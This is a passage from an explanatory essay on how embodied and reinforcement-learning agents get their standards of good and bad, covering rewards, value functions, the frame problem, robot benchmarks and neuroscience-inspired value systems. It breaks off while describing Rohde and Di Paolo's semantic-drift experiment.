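# Embodied AI and the value-function problem: how artificial agents learn what counts as good or bad

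## Reward, value and embodiment: the background

Embodied AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with agents acting through a physical or simulated body. Such an agent must keep choosing among movements that lead to different situations, so it needs a standard for which situations are better for it. The value-function problem is the question of what that standard is and where it comes from.

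*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook in the field, uses a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office as a running example. As its battery runs down, the robot can either enter the next room, where there may be more cans, or return to its charging station. Its sensors give the positions of the walls and the door, and its gauge gives the battery level, but none of these readings ranks one option above the other. Reinforcement learning is the most common way to give a machine that ranking. The machine learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, called the reward.

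### The agent and its environment

The theory divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives some description of the environment's current *state* and selects an *action*. One step later, the agent receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, and the environment enters a new state. The *reward function* is the rule that determines the reward. A *policy* describes the agent's behavior as the probability of each action in each state.

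*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of the textbook, works this out for the can-collecting robot with only two states, battery high and battery low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and going back to recharge earns 0. If the battery dies during a search and a person has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

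The same chapter treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including the robot's motors, joints and sensors. The calculation of the reward also belongs to the environment, even if it happens in a circuit inside the robot's casing. The reward "defines the task facing the agent", so the agent must be unable to alter it. This convention is sensible for an engineer, but it means that a goal can enter the formalism only from outside the agent.

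Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis states that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a stream of single numbers, called rewards. They defend the hypothesis by its usefulness. For example, researchers have taught robots to walk with a reward proportional to forward motion, and to leave mazes with a reward of −1 for every step spent inside.

### From reward to value

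An agent that looked only at the next reward would never walk down an empty corridor to reach something good at the end. So the quantity to maximize is the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, usually with a discount:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the next reward counts, while if it is close to 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Any discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite when the task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

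The *value function* gives, for each state $s$, the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

A state's value can be higher or lower than its immediate reward. In one of the textbook's examples, an agent moves at random over a grid of 25 squares, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one special square earns a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the agent is sent to a place where it is likely to hit the edge. Another special square earns the agent only 5, but its value is 5.3 because the agent is sent somewhere with higher expected future reward.

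An agent can learn such values from experience. The simplest method averages, for each state, the returns that followed each visit. With enough visits, the average approaches the true value. Faster methods use a relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman: the value of a state equals the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state.

### A corridor with a charging dock

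The Bellman relation makes it easy to calculate values by hand in a small case. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor three cells long, with a charging dock at the right-hand end. It rolls one cell to the right at each step. Reaching the dock gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Work backwards from the dock. From the nearest cell the next step earns 1 and nothing follows, so that cell is worth 1. From the middle cell the next step earns 0 and leads to a cell worth 1, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The far cell is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A robot that has learned these three numbers, and knows which move leads to which cell, can find the dock from anywhere in the corridor by moving toward the higher number. (Without the discount all three cells would be worth 1, and the numbers would give it no direction at all.)

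Now leave the corridor, the robot and its movements as they are, and change only the reward.

| Reward function | Far cell | Middle cell | Nearest cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 on arrival | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| −1 on arrival | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 1 on arrival, minus 0.6 for every move | −0.816 | −0.24 | 0.4 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of every cell depends on the reward, and with no reward anywhere the robot has nothing to learn. Multiplying the reward for reaching the dock by ten doesn't change how the cells rank, but reversing its sign makes the dock the worst place to go. If each move carries a penalty of 0.6 and the robot can stand still without penalty, it does best to continue to the dock from the nearest cell and stay put in the other two.

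The learned value function depends on the reward for its standard of good and bad. From experience in the corridor, the robot can learn that the middle cell is worth 0.9 if arrival is worth 1, but not that arrival should be worth 1. *Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, states that rewards are primary, that values are predictions of them, and that "without rewards there could be no values".

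The calculation doesn't include the robot's battery, although a reader would naturally assume that the dock is good because the robot needs electricity. If a square of yellow paint replaced the dock and the reward stayed at 1, the values would still be 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The calculation therefore leaves out whatever makes the dock good for the robot, as opposed to good according to the reward function.

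### Two meanings of "value function"

In the textbook sense, a value function is a prediction that an agent forms from its own experience, but much of the literature on embodied agents uses the phrase for something else. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge ask for a "truly intrinsic value function" and object that embodied AI lets people outside the agent define and control the one it has. This request makes little sense if they mean the textbook value function, which is already about as internal as anything in the system. They mean something closer to the reward function, or to whatever the reward function is based on, which makes outcomes good or bad in the first place.

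Roboticists use the related term *value system* for a part of a robot or a brain that signals whether an action turned out well and so steers learning. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for the basis on which a self-driving car might weigh safety against comfort, efficiency and traffic law. The *enactive approach* is a school of cognitive science which holds that a living thing's world becomes meaningful through what it does to keep itself going. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) take this approach and define value by how a situation affects the survival of a self-sustaining process, without reference to a signal.

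These writers are trying to identify whatever determines what counts as good or bad for an agent, and *standard of evaluation* is a safer name for it. In the corridor, the standard is the rule that arrival gives a reward of 1, and the value function is the list 0.81, 0.9, 1. People who confuse the two can misunderstand each other without noticing. A reinforcement-learning researcher who says the agent works out its own values is right about the value function, and an enactive critic who says its values come from the designer is right about the standard.

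*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) separates the question of whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether its criteria of success come from the agent or from outside. A program that learns from labelled examples fails on both counts, since people supply the labels and the labels are the criterion. A control system, such as one that holds a machine to a set course, can measure at every moment how far it is from its target, but people chose the target. Reinforcement learning does better on self-evaluation, because the agent can judge a whole course of action by its effects, including delayed ones. But its criteria are still in the reward function, which is external. Sutton co-wrote the textbook, so this concession comes from a proponent of the method.

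### Two senses of embodied AI

"Embodied AI" is ambiguous too. In its older sense, it refers to a research programme that opposed the view of intelligence as the manipulation of symbols. The programme began with Rodney Brooks's robots in the late 1980s, as Froese and Ziemke recount in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009). Its aim was at least as much scientific as practical. In *New Robotics*, a 2005 statement of the programme's design principles, Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard call the method "understanding by building", which means making a robot that walks or grasps in order to learn how animals do so. They are interested in the claim that a body's shape and materials do work that would otherwise require computation, and they regard the claim that intelligence merely requires a body as trivial. Their main example is the passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs with no motor or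 processor. It walks down a slope by gravity alone because of the shape of its feet, its soft heels and its swinging arms, but it stops working if the angle of the slope changes. One of the design principles concerns value, or why an agent does anything in the first place.

The phrase "embodied AI" now more often refers to robots that run on large learned models. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) define the field by agents that act on their environment and learn from its reaction. They contrast these agents with language models, whose basic training uses a fixed body of text assembled by engineers. But robotics has borrowed heavily from language models. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes two early steps: PaLM-E fed sensor readings into a language model alongside words, and RT-2 added robot actions to such a model's output vocabulary. *ETA* (2026) traces the development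 from these systems to today's *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. GR00T N1, for humanoid robots, is one example. The terminology is still changing. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the term "physical AI" for systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world under real constraints, and treats embodied AI as a separate notion.

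The newer robots have value functions in the strict sense, and one of them uses the same arithmetic as the corridor example at full scale. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, which first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many kinds of robot and then let it practise. The robot attempts a task, a person sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, and each attempt is labelled with its outcome. A second, smaller network learns a value function from these labels. From the scene and the instruction, it predicts the number of steps left until success, on a scale from −1 to 0, where 0 means the task is finished. In the recordings shown in the paper, the predicted value drops when the robot makes an error and rises when it makes progress.

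The researchers use that prediction to improve the robot's behaviour. For each action in the recordings, they take the reward over the next several steps, add the value of the situation after those steps, and subtract the value of the situation at the start. The result is the action's *advantage*, a measure of how much better things went than expected. They use it to mark each action as good or not, then retrain the robot's main model on all the marked recordings, so that it learns which actions go with a good mark and can produce more of them. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

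The network learned most of the knowledge in its value function, such as how far a crumpled shirt is from being folded and how much a fumbled fold sets the task back, without anyone specifying it. But the outcome labels determine the reward, and they depend on people's view of what counts as a finished task, including the premise that shirts should be folded.

### Three questions

The corridor and laundry cases don't settle whether a body needs a standard of evaluation to act. The passive walker walks down its slope without one, and perhaps a body that fits its surroundings closely enough could do without one in other settings too.

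If a standard is needed, a designer may not always be able to write it down. Arrival at a dock is easy to specify, but it is less clear that anyone can write a reward function that includes everything that matters in a kitchen with a child in it.

Even a flawless reward function leaves open whether the standard could ever be the agent's own, since a rule can be correct without mattering to the machine that follows it. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts living things, which keep themselves within the limits they need to survive, with most artificial systems, which work toward objectives defined from outside, and questions whether adding a value system would be enough to close the gap. Some researchers look instead to bodily need, or to *intrinsic motivation*, which an agent computes from its own sensing, acting and learning. For Froese and Ziemke, the answer depends on what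 kind of body an agent must have before its goals are "genuinely its own", and they hold that embodied AI researchers of their day could not answer that question.

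## Why an acting body needs to tell good from bad

A machine can walk down a slope without any standard of evaluation, so having a body and moving it doesn't create the need for one. The argument that an agent needs a standard starts from choice:

1. The world has more features than an agent can take into account.
2. To act well, the agent must respond to the features that matter and ignore the rest.
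3. Whether a feature matters depends on a standard of what is good or bad.
4. So an agent that acts well needs such a standard.

Suppose the can-collecting robot describes its office by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the door is open, the floor is wet or anyone is at the desk. These facts can combine in 2^20 ways, just over a million, and ten more facts would bring the number above a billion. Describing a real office takes far more than 30 facts, so no robot can work out a separate response to every combination.

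Most facts about the room don't affect what the robot should do, and the standard determines which ones do. If the robot earns a reward for each empty can, it needs to know whether a can is empty but can ignore a stain on the carpet. If it is instead rewarded for a clean carpet in the same room, the stain matters, and a can matters only if it leaks.

The premises show that good action is good by some standard, but they do not support the conclusion that the agent contains that standard or uses it to decide. A doorstop can hold a door open well without evaluating anything, because its maker did the evaluating beforehand. Showing that an agent must evaluate for itself requires explaining why nobody could do the evaluating in advance. The main reason to think nobody could comes from the *frame problem*.

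### The frame problem

The frame problem began as a technical difficulty for programs that reason in formal logic. To work out the result of moving a cup, such a program has to derive that the cup is in a new place and that the cup's colour, the walls and everything else haven't changed. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) uses the name more broadly, for the difficulty of explaining how a machine can think and act in ways that are "adaptively sensitive to context-dependent relevance". The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Wheeler cites, called this Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. However long a robot spends working out the consequences of its actions, it may still have overlooked something important.

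If a programmer gives the robot rules of thumb about what to consider, the robot still has to determine which rule applies, and if it needs another rule for that, the same problem arises again. Wheeler quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus on the same regress in computer vision. To see two dots as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face, and to pick out the features of a face, it must already have identified the setting as one where faces are likely. Nor can the program retrieve only the relevant items from memory, because it would have to retrieve an item to judge its relevance.

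One reply is that people don't consider everything either. They use shortcuts, such as ignoring whatever two options have in common, and settle for a choice that is good enough. Wheeler thinks this helps little. If a person uses a shortcut only in situations it suits, something has to recognise those situations. If the shortcut applies everywhere, it leaves fewer things to consider, but there is no reason to expect that the ones it removes will be irrelevant.

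AI research could make progress despite this because it mostly worked in small, closed worlds. In such a world, the designer can list every context that could arise and every factor that could matter in each, so the program never has to find out what is relevant. The textbook version of the can-collecting robot works in a world like this. It has two states, battery high and battery low, and its designers have already decided that nothing else in the office matters.

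Adding a standard of evaluation doesn't solve the frame problem. A robot with a reward for cans still has to learn which of its million situations lead to cans. But without a standard, no feature of those situations would be more relevant than any other.

### Letting the world serve as its own model

Rodney Brooks's solution was to drop the internal description that gives the logical program so much to update. A robot that keeps sensing its surroundings can use the world itself instead of a stored model. Its motors change its situation, its sensors detect the change, and the new readings steer the motors. This cycle is a closed *sensorimotor loop*.

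Wheeler describes a robot that Franceschini and colleagues built in 1992 to travel toward a light without hitting anything. Its main visual system, partly inspired by the eye of a fly, detects only motion, so the robot is blind when it stands still. Each movement gives it a rough, temporary map of the obstacles nearby, which it uses to pick the clear heading closest to the direction of the light. It then moves and builds a new map, so the map is never out of date for long.

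Froese and Ziemke accept that a robot so tightly connected to its surroundings avoids the problem of outdated descriptions, but they think the frame problem has "reemerged" as the question of how to give the system a perspective on what is relevant to its situation. Guckelsberger and Salge explain this with Wheeler's two-part definition from 2005. The first part is how a system can take account of the changes that matter in a changing world and ignore the others. The second is how it can retrieve and revise just the beliefs relevant to what it is doing. On their reading of Froese and Ziemke, the sensorimotor loop deals only with the first part, and the agent still cannot assign relevance itself.

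The division is not exact, because the first part of the definition already concerns the changes *that matter*. A loop keeps a robot up to date with whatever its sensors register, but it doesn't determine which of those changes matter. The builders of Franceschini's robot decided that it should approach light and avoid obstacles, and they wired in both decisions. Many roboticists instead use an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many controllers and keeps the best, so that no engineer has to work out which signals are relevant. But the algorithm needs a score to rank the controllers, and that score is a standard of evaluation.

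Wheeler has a better case for the view that a mechanism can be sensitive to relevance without consulting any standard. A female cricket finds a mate by walking toward the male's song. In the roboticist Barbara Webb's model, the eardrum nearer to the sound vibrates more strongly, and the cricket turns to that side. Two nerve cells connect the ears to the legs, and their activity dies away at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song. A sound with a different rhythm doesn't drive the legs properly, so the cricket doesn't need to classify sounds and then decide which matter. Wheeler concludes that the mechanism already has its context built in when the right sound triggers it.

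The cricket therefore acts well without representing that mates are good. The evaluation happened through natural selection, over many generations in which females with badly tuned nerve cells left fewer offspring. Wheeler thinks it makes no important difference if the mechanism is learned instead, so his point also applies to trained robots. But a mechanism of this kind only solves what he calls the *intra-context* problem, which is acting fluently within one type of situation. The *inter-context* problem is adapting when new types of situation keep turning up and nobody can say how many there will be. For that he proposes systems whose parts continuously influence one another so that the whole can reorganise itself, though this is much less definite than the cricket's two-cell mechanism.

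### The value principle

Pfeifer and colleagues' *value principle* is a design principle about why an agent does anything at all, and they distinguish two forms of value. Value is *explicit* if an action triggers a particular neural or hormonal signal inside the agent that adjusts learning. They take the idea of such a value system from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. Value is *implicit* if no signal inside the agent marks anything as good, but an outside observer can describe the agent's construction as good for it. Their example is a network with Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between units that are active at the same time. The network picks up correlations, which are useful to have, so an observer can say that the learning rule constitutes value for the agent.

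By this definition, the cricket's tuned nerve cells count as implicit value too. The category is very broad, and it depends on the observer's judgement of what is useful. Hebbian learning does not favour correlations that help the agent. In a kitchen, a Hebbian network would learn that the refrigerator hums when its motor warms up as readily as it would learn that the stove is hot when it glows.

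Pfeifer and colleagues call value systems "central to agent design" and say the problem of how to design them must be resolved somehow, but they acknowledge that no solution was generally accepted in 2005. They don't pursue the problem further because their article is mainly about bodies and materials. Froese and Ziemke find the principle about value systems the most questionable of Pfeifer and colleagues' principles, because a designer can add a value signal without making anything matter to the robot.

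### Thermostats and running machines

A thermostat constantly compares the temperature of the room with an explicit standard, its setting, and switches the heating on or off. The computer scientist Stan Franklin counted thermostats among the agents whose one overriding concern is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke, who quote him, regard this "concern" as a metaphor because the goal belongs to the designer.

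The thermostat is also a poor example of an agent that copes with relevance, because its engineer decided that only temperature mattered and gave it no other input. It keeps the heating on when someone leaves a window open in January, and it responds to a house fire only by turning the heating off once the room is warm enough.

The passive walker has no standard and no choice to make, so it is hardly an agent. Puppy, a four-legged robot that Pfeifer and colleagues also describe, is a harder case because it has motors. Four motors at the hips and shoulders swing the legs back and forth in a fixed rhythm. The robot has no sensory feedback apart from the motors' own position control, and its controller does not distinguish a leg on the ground from one in the air. Even so, the springs in the legs, the flexible spine and gravity turn the swinging into a stable run, with moments when all four feet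 are off the ground.

The robot Puppy shows that a body can solve a difficult movement problem without evaluating anything. It runs at 20 to 50 centimetres per second, depending on the delay between its front and hind legs. But the experimenters choose both the delay and the floor, which must be slippery enough for the feet to slide a little. Puppy has no way to determine where to run or whether running is a good idea.

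According to Pfeifer and colleagues, the more a machine relies on the physics of its body, the less control it needs, but the narrower the range of surroundings in which it works. They contrast the passive walker with Honda's humanoid robot, which can climb stairs, push a cart and open a door, but needs extremely complex control to do so. Complex control does not necessarily require evaluation, because a controller could in principle consist entirely of fixed routines. Robots that learn by imitation come close to this.

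### Robots that only imitate

Many vision-language-action models learn most of what they can do from demonstrations. People operate a robot, and the recordings pair each camera image and instruction with the operator's movement. Training reduces the difference between the network's movements and the operator's, so an accurate copy of a clumsy grasp scores better than a good grasp of a different kind. When the robot later works alone, the network does not compute a reward or predict total future reward.

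A robot of this kind can put a mug on a shelf without a value function at run time, so not every capable agent needs one. Its behavior still depends on a standard, which came from its operators. They reached for the mug rather than the edge of the table because they wanted the mug on the shelf, and the robot learned habits that reflect that preference, somewhat as natural selection tuned the cricket. But the cricket's mechanism doesn't respond when the song is wrong, whereas the network produces a movement for any image, including images of situations in which no operator showed it what to do.

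If a robot borrows its standard of good and bad from its teachers, it should do worse in situations they didn't cover. Tests on variants of LIBERO, a common set of simulated tasks for robot arms, support this. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that even minor changes, such as moving the camera or altering the robot's starting pose, could drastically reduce performance. Rewording the instruction did less harm than most other changes, but the researchers doubt that this was because the models understood the new wording.

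Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *LIBERO-MOR*, with seven models and 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. They kept each task's goal and success criterion the same. The models succeeded in 79 to 97% of attempts without disturbances, but in only 40 to 63% with them.

Many of these failures have little to do with relevance. The most damaging disturbance was an obstruction that hid part of the scene, and a robot with an excellent value function would also struggle to grasp what it couldn't see. Two of the disturbances are more informative because they add something that the robot ought to ignore:

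| What the researchers added | Share of normal success that remained |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant object in the scene | 78% on average, the mildest of the 22 disturbances |
| Irrelevant content in the instruction | 48.5% on average, but below 2% for two models even at the mildest strength |

The models were fairly good at ignoring a stray object. With stray words, five of them kept roughly 60 to 73% of their normal success rate at the mildest strength, while OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA failed almost every time. So imitation can teach a robot to ignore some irrelevant things, but whether it does depends on the model and the type of distraction. OpenVLA-OFT coped much better when Chen and colleagues merely rephrased the instruction, which suggests a specific fault in how it handles competing instructions, since a general inability to tell what matters would probably have caused failures more widely.

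New tasks are harder than disturbed versions of old ones. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks they had not trained for. On average, they succeeded 32.9% of the time on tasks similar to the training data and 7.2% of the time on tasks that departed from it. Nine of the 12 scored zero on tasks in the second group that required combining abilities. The researchers point out that imitation may lead a model to exploit recurring correlations between what it sees and how the demonstrator moved. For example, a model could learn to reach for the place where a mug usually stands, and this flaw would go unnoticed until the mug was somewhere else.

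Rewarding a robot during training evidently doesn't guarantee that it will recognise what matters in a new situation. SimpleVLA-RL, which had further training by reinforcement learning, has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, but in the study's new tests it scored 8.0% and came second to last. A reward can help with narrower problems. *RobustVLA* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning, applied after the initial training, that made a model more resilient to random errors in its movements.

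Better-chosen training data helped most in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. They identified the weaknesses of one model, $\pi_{0.5}$, and trained it further on scenarios that targeted them. On held-out scenarios, its score rose by 72.4 points for new tasks and by 31.8 points under a combination of disturbances. Training on an existing dataset with one disturbance at a time raised the combined-disturbance score by only 10.9 points, although it used more successful examples. The targeted training produced large gains without adding a value function, but the researchers had worked out which situations the robot needed to see, so they did part of the evaluation themselves when they chose the data.

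### Feelings without explicit goals

The psychologist Amitai Shenhav raises a related problem in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, arguing that existing theories don't explain how people come to pursue one goal rather than another. Models of decision-making usually take the goal as given because the experimenter supplies it in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, someone writing a grant application could also answer the phone, eat or go to the gym. If some inner controller picks among these goals, the theory has to explain what guides the controller.

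Shenhav's solution is to remove goals from the explanation. He proposes that *affect* is the only form of value that drives motivated behaviour. Affect is any feeling that varies from good to bad and from calm to aroused, including faint and nearly neutral feelings. Every situation that a person experiences, remembers or imagines comes with such feelings, which are stronger when the situation seems likely or close. The available actions make some of these situations more probable and others less, which creates a gradient that the person follows toward what would feel better and away from what would feel worse. The grant writer keeps writing because missing the deadline would feel bad, and goes to lunch when hunger becomes more pressing. In Shenhav's account, the goals that an observer might attribute to the writer are by-products of these feelings.

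At a seminar in March 2026, Amitai Shenhav suggested that the brain "may not represent goals explicitly", according to the organiser's report, *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026). If so, relevance also has to be defined differently. A stimulus is relevant because it is connected to an expected outcome that carries strong feeling, whether or not it matches a goal.

Shenhav therefore questions the role of goals, but his theory still depends on evaluation. It requires more evaluation than most theories do, because it holds that a person is always registering how several possible futures would feel. It doesn't need a single overall score, since different feelings can influence different actions at the same time. At the seminar, though, he spoke of one value code common to all of them, which is closer to the shared currency that his paper treats as optional. *Goal-Driven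 Cognition in the Brain* (2014) disagrees with him about goals and argues that the brain's architecture puts them first. But it too relies on evaluation, because a person carefully weighs costs and benefits before committing to a goal and has a different effective value function afterwards.

The evidence for the affective theory is still thin. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* found that the brain circuits that predict people's behaviour also predict affective processes such as arousal. The researchers call this consistent with theories like Shenhav's. But the incentive was money, and they acknowledge that participants may have been pursuing the money, a feeling, or both.

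The philosopher Rosa Cao asked at the seminar whether the theory was just reinforcement learning with affect as the reward. Shenhav partly agreed, but said that standard reinforcement learning requires the value of every action in advance, while a person only has to evaluate the few outcomes they have in mind at the moment. This makes the calculation manageable, but it relies on the right outcomes coming to mind. A cook who forgets the stove may judge correctly how a fire would feel, but fail to think of the fire at all. Shenhav's paper attributes the outcomes that come to mind to deliberate search, cues in the surroundings and chains of association, and solving the frame problem requires explaining how these processes work.

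Shenhav limits the theory to motivated behaviour and excludes habits that run without any evaluation. He therefore accepts that people sometimes act as an imitation-trained robot does, but doubts that they do so often. When Hadi suggested that a network with suitable learned dynamics could manage without explicit goals or values, Shenhav answered that it would need a ready-made response for every combination of surroundings and goal. That might be enough for an Atari game, but he thought even brushing one's teeth involves too many interruptions and competing aims.

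### Evaluation before and during action

To act well, an agent needs behaviour that has been shaped by evaluation, but it doesn't need an explicit value function. The evaluation can happen before the agent acts, through natural selection, an engineer's choice of sensors or the judgement of people who demonstrate a task. Evaluating in advance works as long as the evaluators can foresee the situations the agent will meet. Wheeler's open-ended contexts and Shenhav's interruptions suggest that they often can't. The poor results on new tasks fit this view but don't prove it, since well-chosen data recovered much of the lost performance.

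Suppose a laundry robot finds a cat sleeping among the towels. If none of its demonstrations included an animal, it has not been trained to stop. A robot that predicts and evaluates the outcomes of its actions has a better chance of avoiding harm, but only if its value function counts harm to the cat as bad. If the value function measures only folded laundry, the robot would treat the cat as an obstacle to folding.

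## Value modules in robots, and an experiment against them

In the 1990s, some roboticists borrowed the idea of a value system from neuroscience so that robots could evaluate outcomes while acting. They built it as a circuit separate from the rest of the controller. Other researchers in embodied AI objected that such a circuit could not keep its meaning as the robot's behaviour changed, and two of them built a simulation to show this.

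### Edelman's value systems

Edelman began from the fact that no two nervous systems have the same fine wiring, so an inherited list of muscle commands would fit hardly any individual. In his theory of neuronal group selection, reviewed in *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993), the brain tries out many variants of a behaviour and strengthens the connections behind those that turn out well, much as natural selection preserves successful variants of an organism.

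This kind of selection needs a criterion, which Edelman places in inherited value systems. One of his examples is "seeing is better than not seeing". When the centre of the retina becomes strongly stimulated, the model strengthens the synapses that were active shortly before, since they may have helped cause the stimulation. This rule responds only to the result and doesn't specify how the eye should move. In *Value-dependent selection in the brain* (1994), Friston, Tononi and colleagues connect the idea with the brain's neuromodulatory systems, which respond to cues that mattered in evolution. These systems have diffuse connections that carry the response to large areas of the brain, where it can alter how synapses change.

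Edelman's group tested the theory on Darwin III, a simulated creature with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm. It stays in one place while objects move across its field of view, and at first its arm flails. When the hand comes close to an object, the value system for reaching becomes active, and the connections that were active just before grow stronger. With practice, the movements converge on the target. The group also built a wheeled robot about a metre high, with a related simulation, Darwin IV, as its nervous system. It learned to follow a moving light and to collect and sort coloured blocks, guided by value signals from a conductive snout that touched them.

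When the researchers removed the value networks from Darwin III, its behaviour no longer converged, and Darwin IV failed in the same way. This confirms that the models need their value circuits, but it is weak evidence about brains, because the designers had made learning in the models depend on the value signal.

### Rutkowska's objection

Other roboticists took up value systems during the 1990s. In *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued that an autonomous robot must have some means of judging what is good for it, an idea continued in the value principle of Pfeifer and colleagues. They also noticed that a very specific value system leaves the robot little flexibility, while a very general one barely constrains what it does. For instance, a robot that values "hand near the cup" can learn only to reach, while one that values "something changed" would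 favour reaching for the cup, waving at it and knocking it over about equally. Researchers went on to devise many such systems, but *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) found little work comparing their performance.

The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska had already asked whether value systems of this kind were a "vestigial 'ghost in the machine'". Rutkowska (1996), in *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development*, points out that "hand near the object" is an observer's description of the task, which the designers of Darwin III turned into a working part of the creature. Unlike the goals of classical AI programs, this value doesn't select or plan movements, but it fixes the outcome of development in advance.

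Rutkowska's clearest case is a robot that Scheier and Pfeifer built in 1995. It learned to tell apart objects it could grasp, objects it could push and objects it should ignore, but it needed one explicit value scheme for grasping and another for pushing. Human infants also slap and shake things. The robot was physically able to do both and might have done so by accident, but it could never have learned either behaviour without a value scheme to reinforce it. Rutkowska doubts that infants inherit a separate value for every behaviour they develop.

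She also objects to crediting the value scheme to evolution, which she calls "buck passing" unless someone explains how the scheme evolved. Evolution may already have produced most of what the theory attributes to individual learning. Newly hatched chicks peck inaccurately at grain and improve over a couple of weeks. If they wear prisms that shift their view sideways, their pecks still cluster more tightly with practice, but around a point to one side of the grain. Rutkowska suggests that the chicks are refining a coordination they were born with, and that Darwin III's training may be similar.

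She accepts that development may require some form of reinforcement. Her argument is mainly against values that specify the behaviour to be learned, and it does not rule out more general values.

### An agent that estimates its own success

Neuroscientists have found cells in the brain stem and limbic system whose activity corresponds to important events and which modify synapses elsewhere. *"Value Signals" and Adaptation* (Rohde and Di Paolo, 2006) aims to show, with a deliberately simple simulation, that these findings don't imply that the cells judge how the animal is doing.

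The agent is a disc on two wheels, steered by a small neural network, and its task is to drive to a light. It has two light sensors, which are either on or off. A sensor is on whenever the light is within its field of view, at any distance, so the agent cannot tell from a single reading how far away the light is. Each field is 180 degrees wide, one centred 60 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the other 60 degrees to the right, so the two overlap in front and leave a gap behind.

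An evolutionary algorithm designed the network. It kept a population of 30 candidates, tested each on sequences of four to six lights in random places, and bred the next generation from the top third. In each trial a candidate's score was

$$F = F_D \cdot F_E + 0.001\,F_D$$

The first factor, $F_D$, measures how much of the distance to each light the agent closes. $F_E$ measures how well one extra output of the network, the *estimate*, tracks the agent's closeness to the light and changes in that closeness. An estimate no better than a constant guess scores zero. Because the score multiplies the factors, a network has to be good at both tasks, but the small second term lets evolution favor some networks over others before any usable estimate exists. The estimate does not affect how the agent moves.

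Rohde and Di Paolo analyse one evolved network in detail. They picked it because it was simple and used the most common strategy. The network's estimate depends only on the two sensors.

| Sensors on | Where the light is | Estimate | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Behind, or absent | About 0 | Drives slowly forward, bearing right |
| Right only | To the right | About 0 | Turns more sharply to the right |
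| Both | Ahead | About 0.5 | Drives almost straight |
| Left only | To the left | About 0.8 | Turns left |

This makes little sense as a judgement, since a light on the left is no better than a light on the right. Still, the estimate is a very good guide to how close the agent is to the light, because of how the agent drives. The agent first turns right until its left sensor picks up the light, and that sensor then stays on for the whole approach. The agent drives nearly straight while both sensors are on, and makes a short left turn each time the light leaves the right sensor's view. The straight stretches get shorter as it nears the light. Once it arrives, it circles the light anticlockwise, which keeps the light on its left.

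For this agent, a dark left sensor means that the search has just begun, two active sensors mean that the approach is under way, and the left sensor alone usually means that the agent is close or has arrived. Averaged over a short period, the three levels give a gradual measure of distance. "Left sensor on is good" is therefore a sound rule for an agent that drives like this, though it would be wrong for one that circled clockwise on arrival.

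In one trial, a new light happened to appear within view of the left sensor. The measured closeness dropped to zero while the estimate stayed high. Rohde and Di Paolo consider the estimate the better measure here because it reflects the agent's "justified optimism" that it will soon reach the light. In reinforcement learning terms, the estimate had become something like a value function, because it was high in situations from which this agent, given how it drove, would soon do well. A value function is always defined for a particular policy, and their next experiment changed the policy.

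### Semantic drift

Rohde and Di Paolo then used the estimate to guide the network's evolution. They kept the estimating part of the network fixed and allowed only three connections, from the sensors to the motors, to evolve. They also replaced the score $F$ with the estimate, so the candidates with the highest estimates survived whether or not they went near the light. This evolution stood in for the learning that value systems are supposed to guide.

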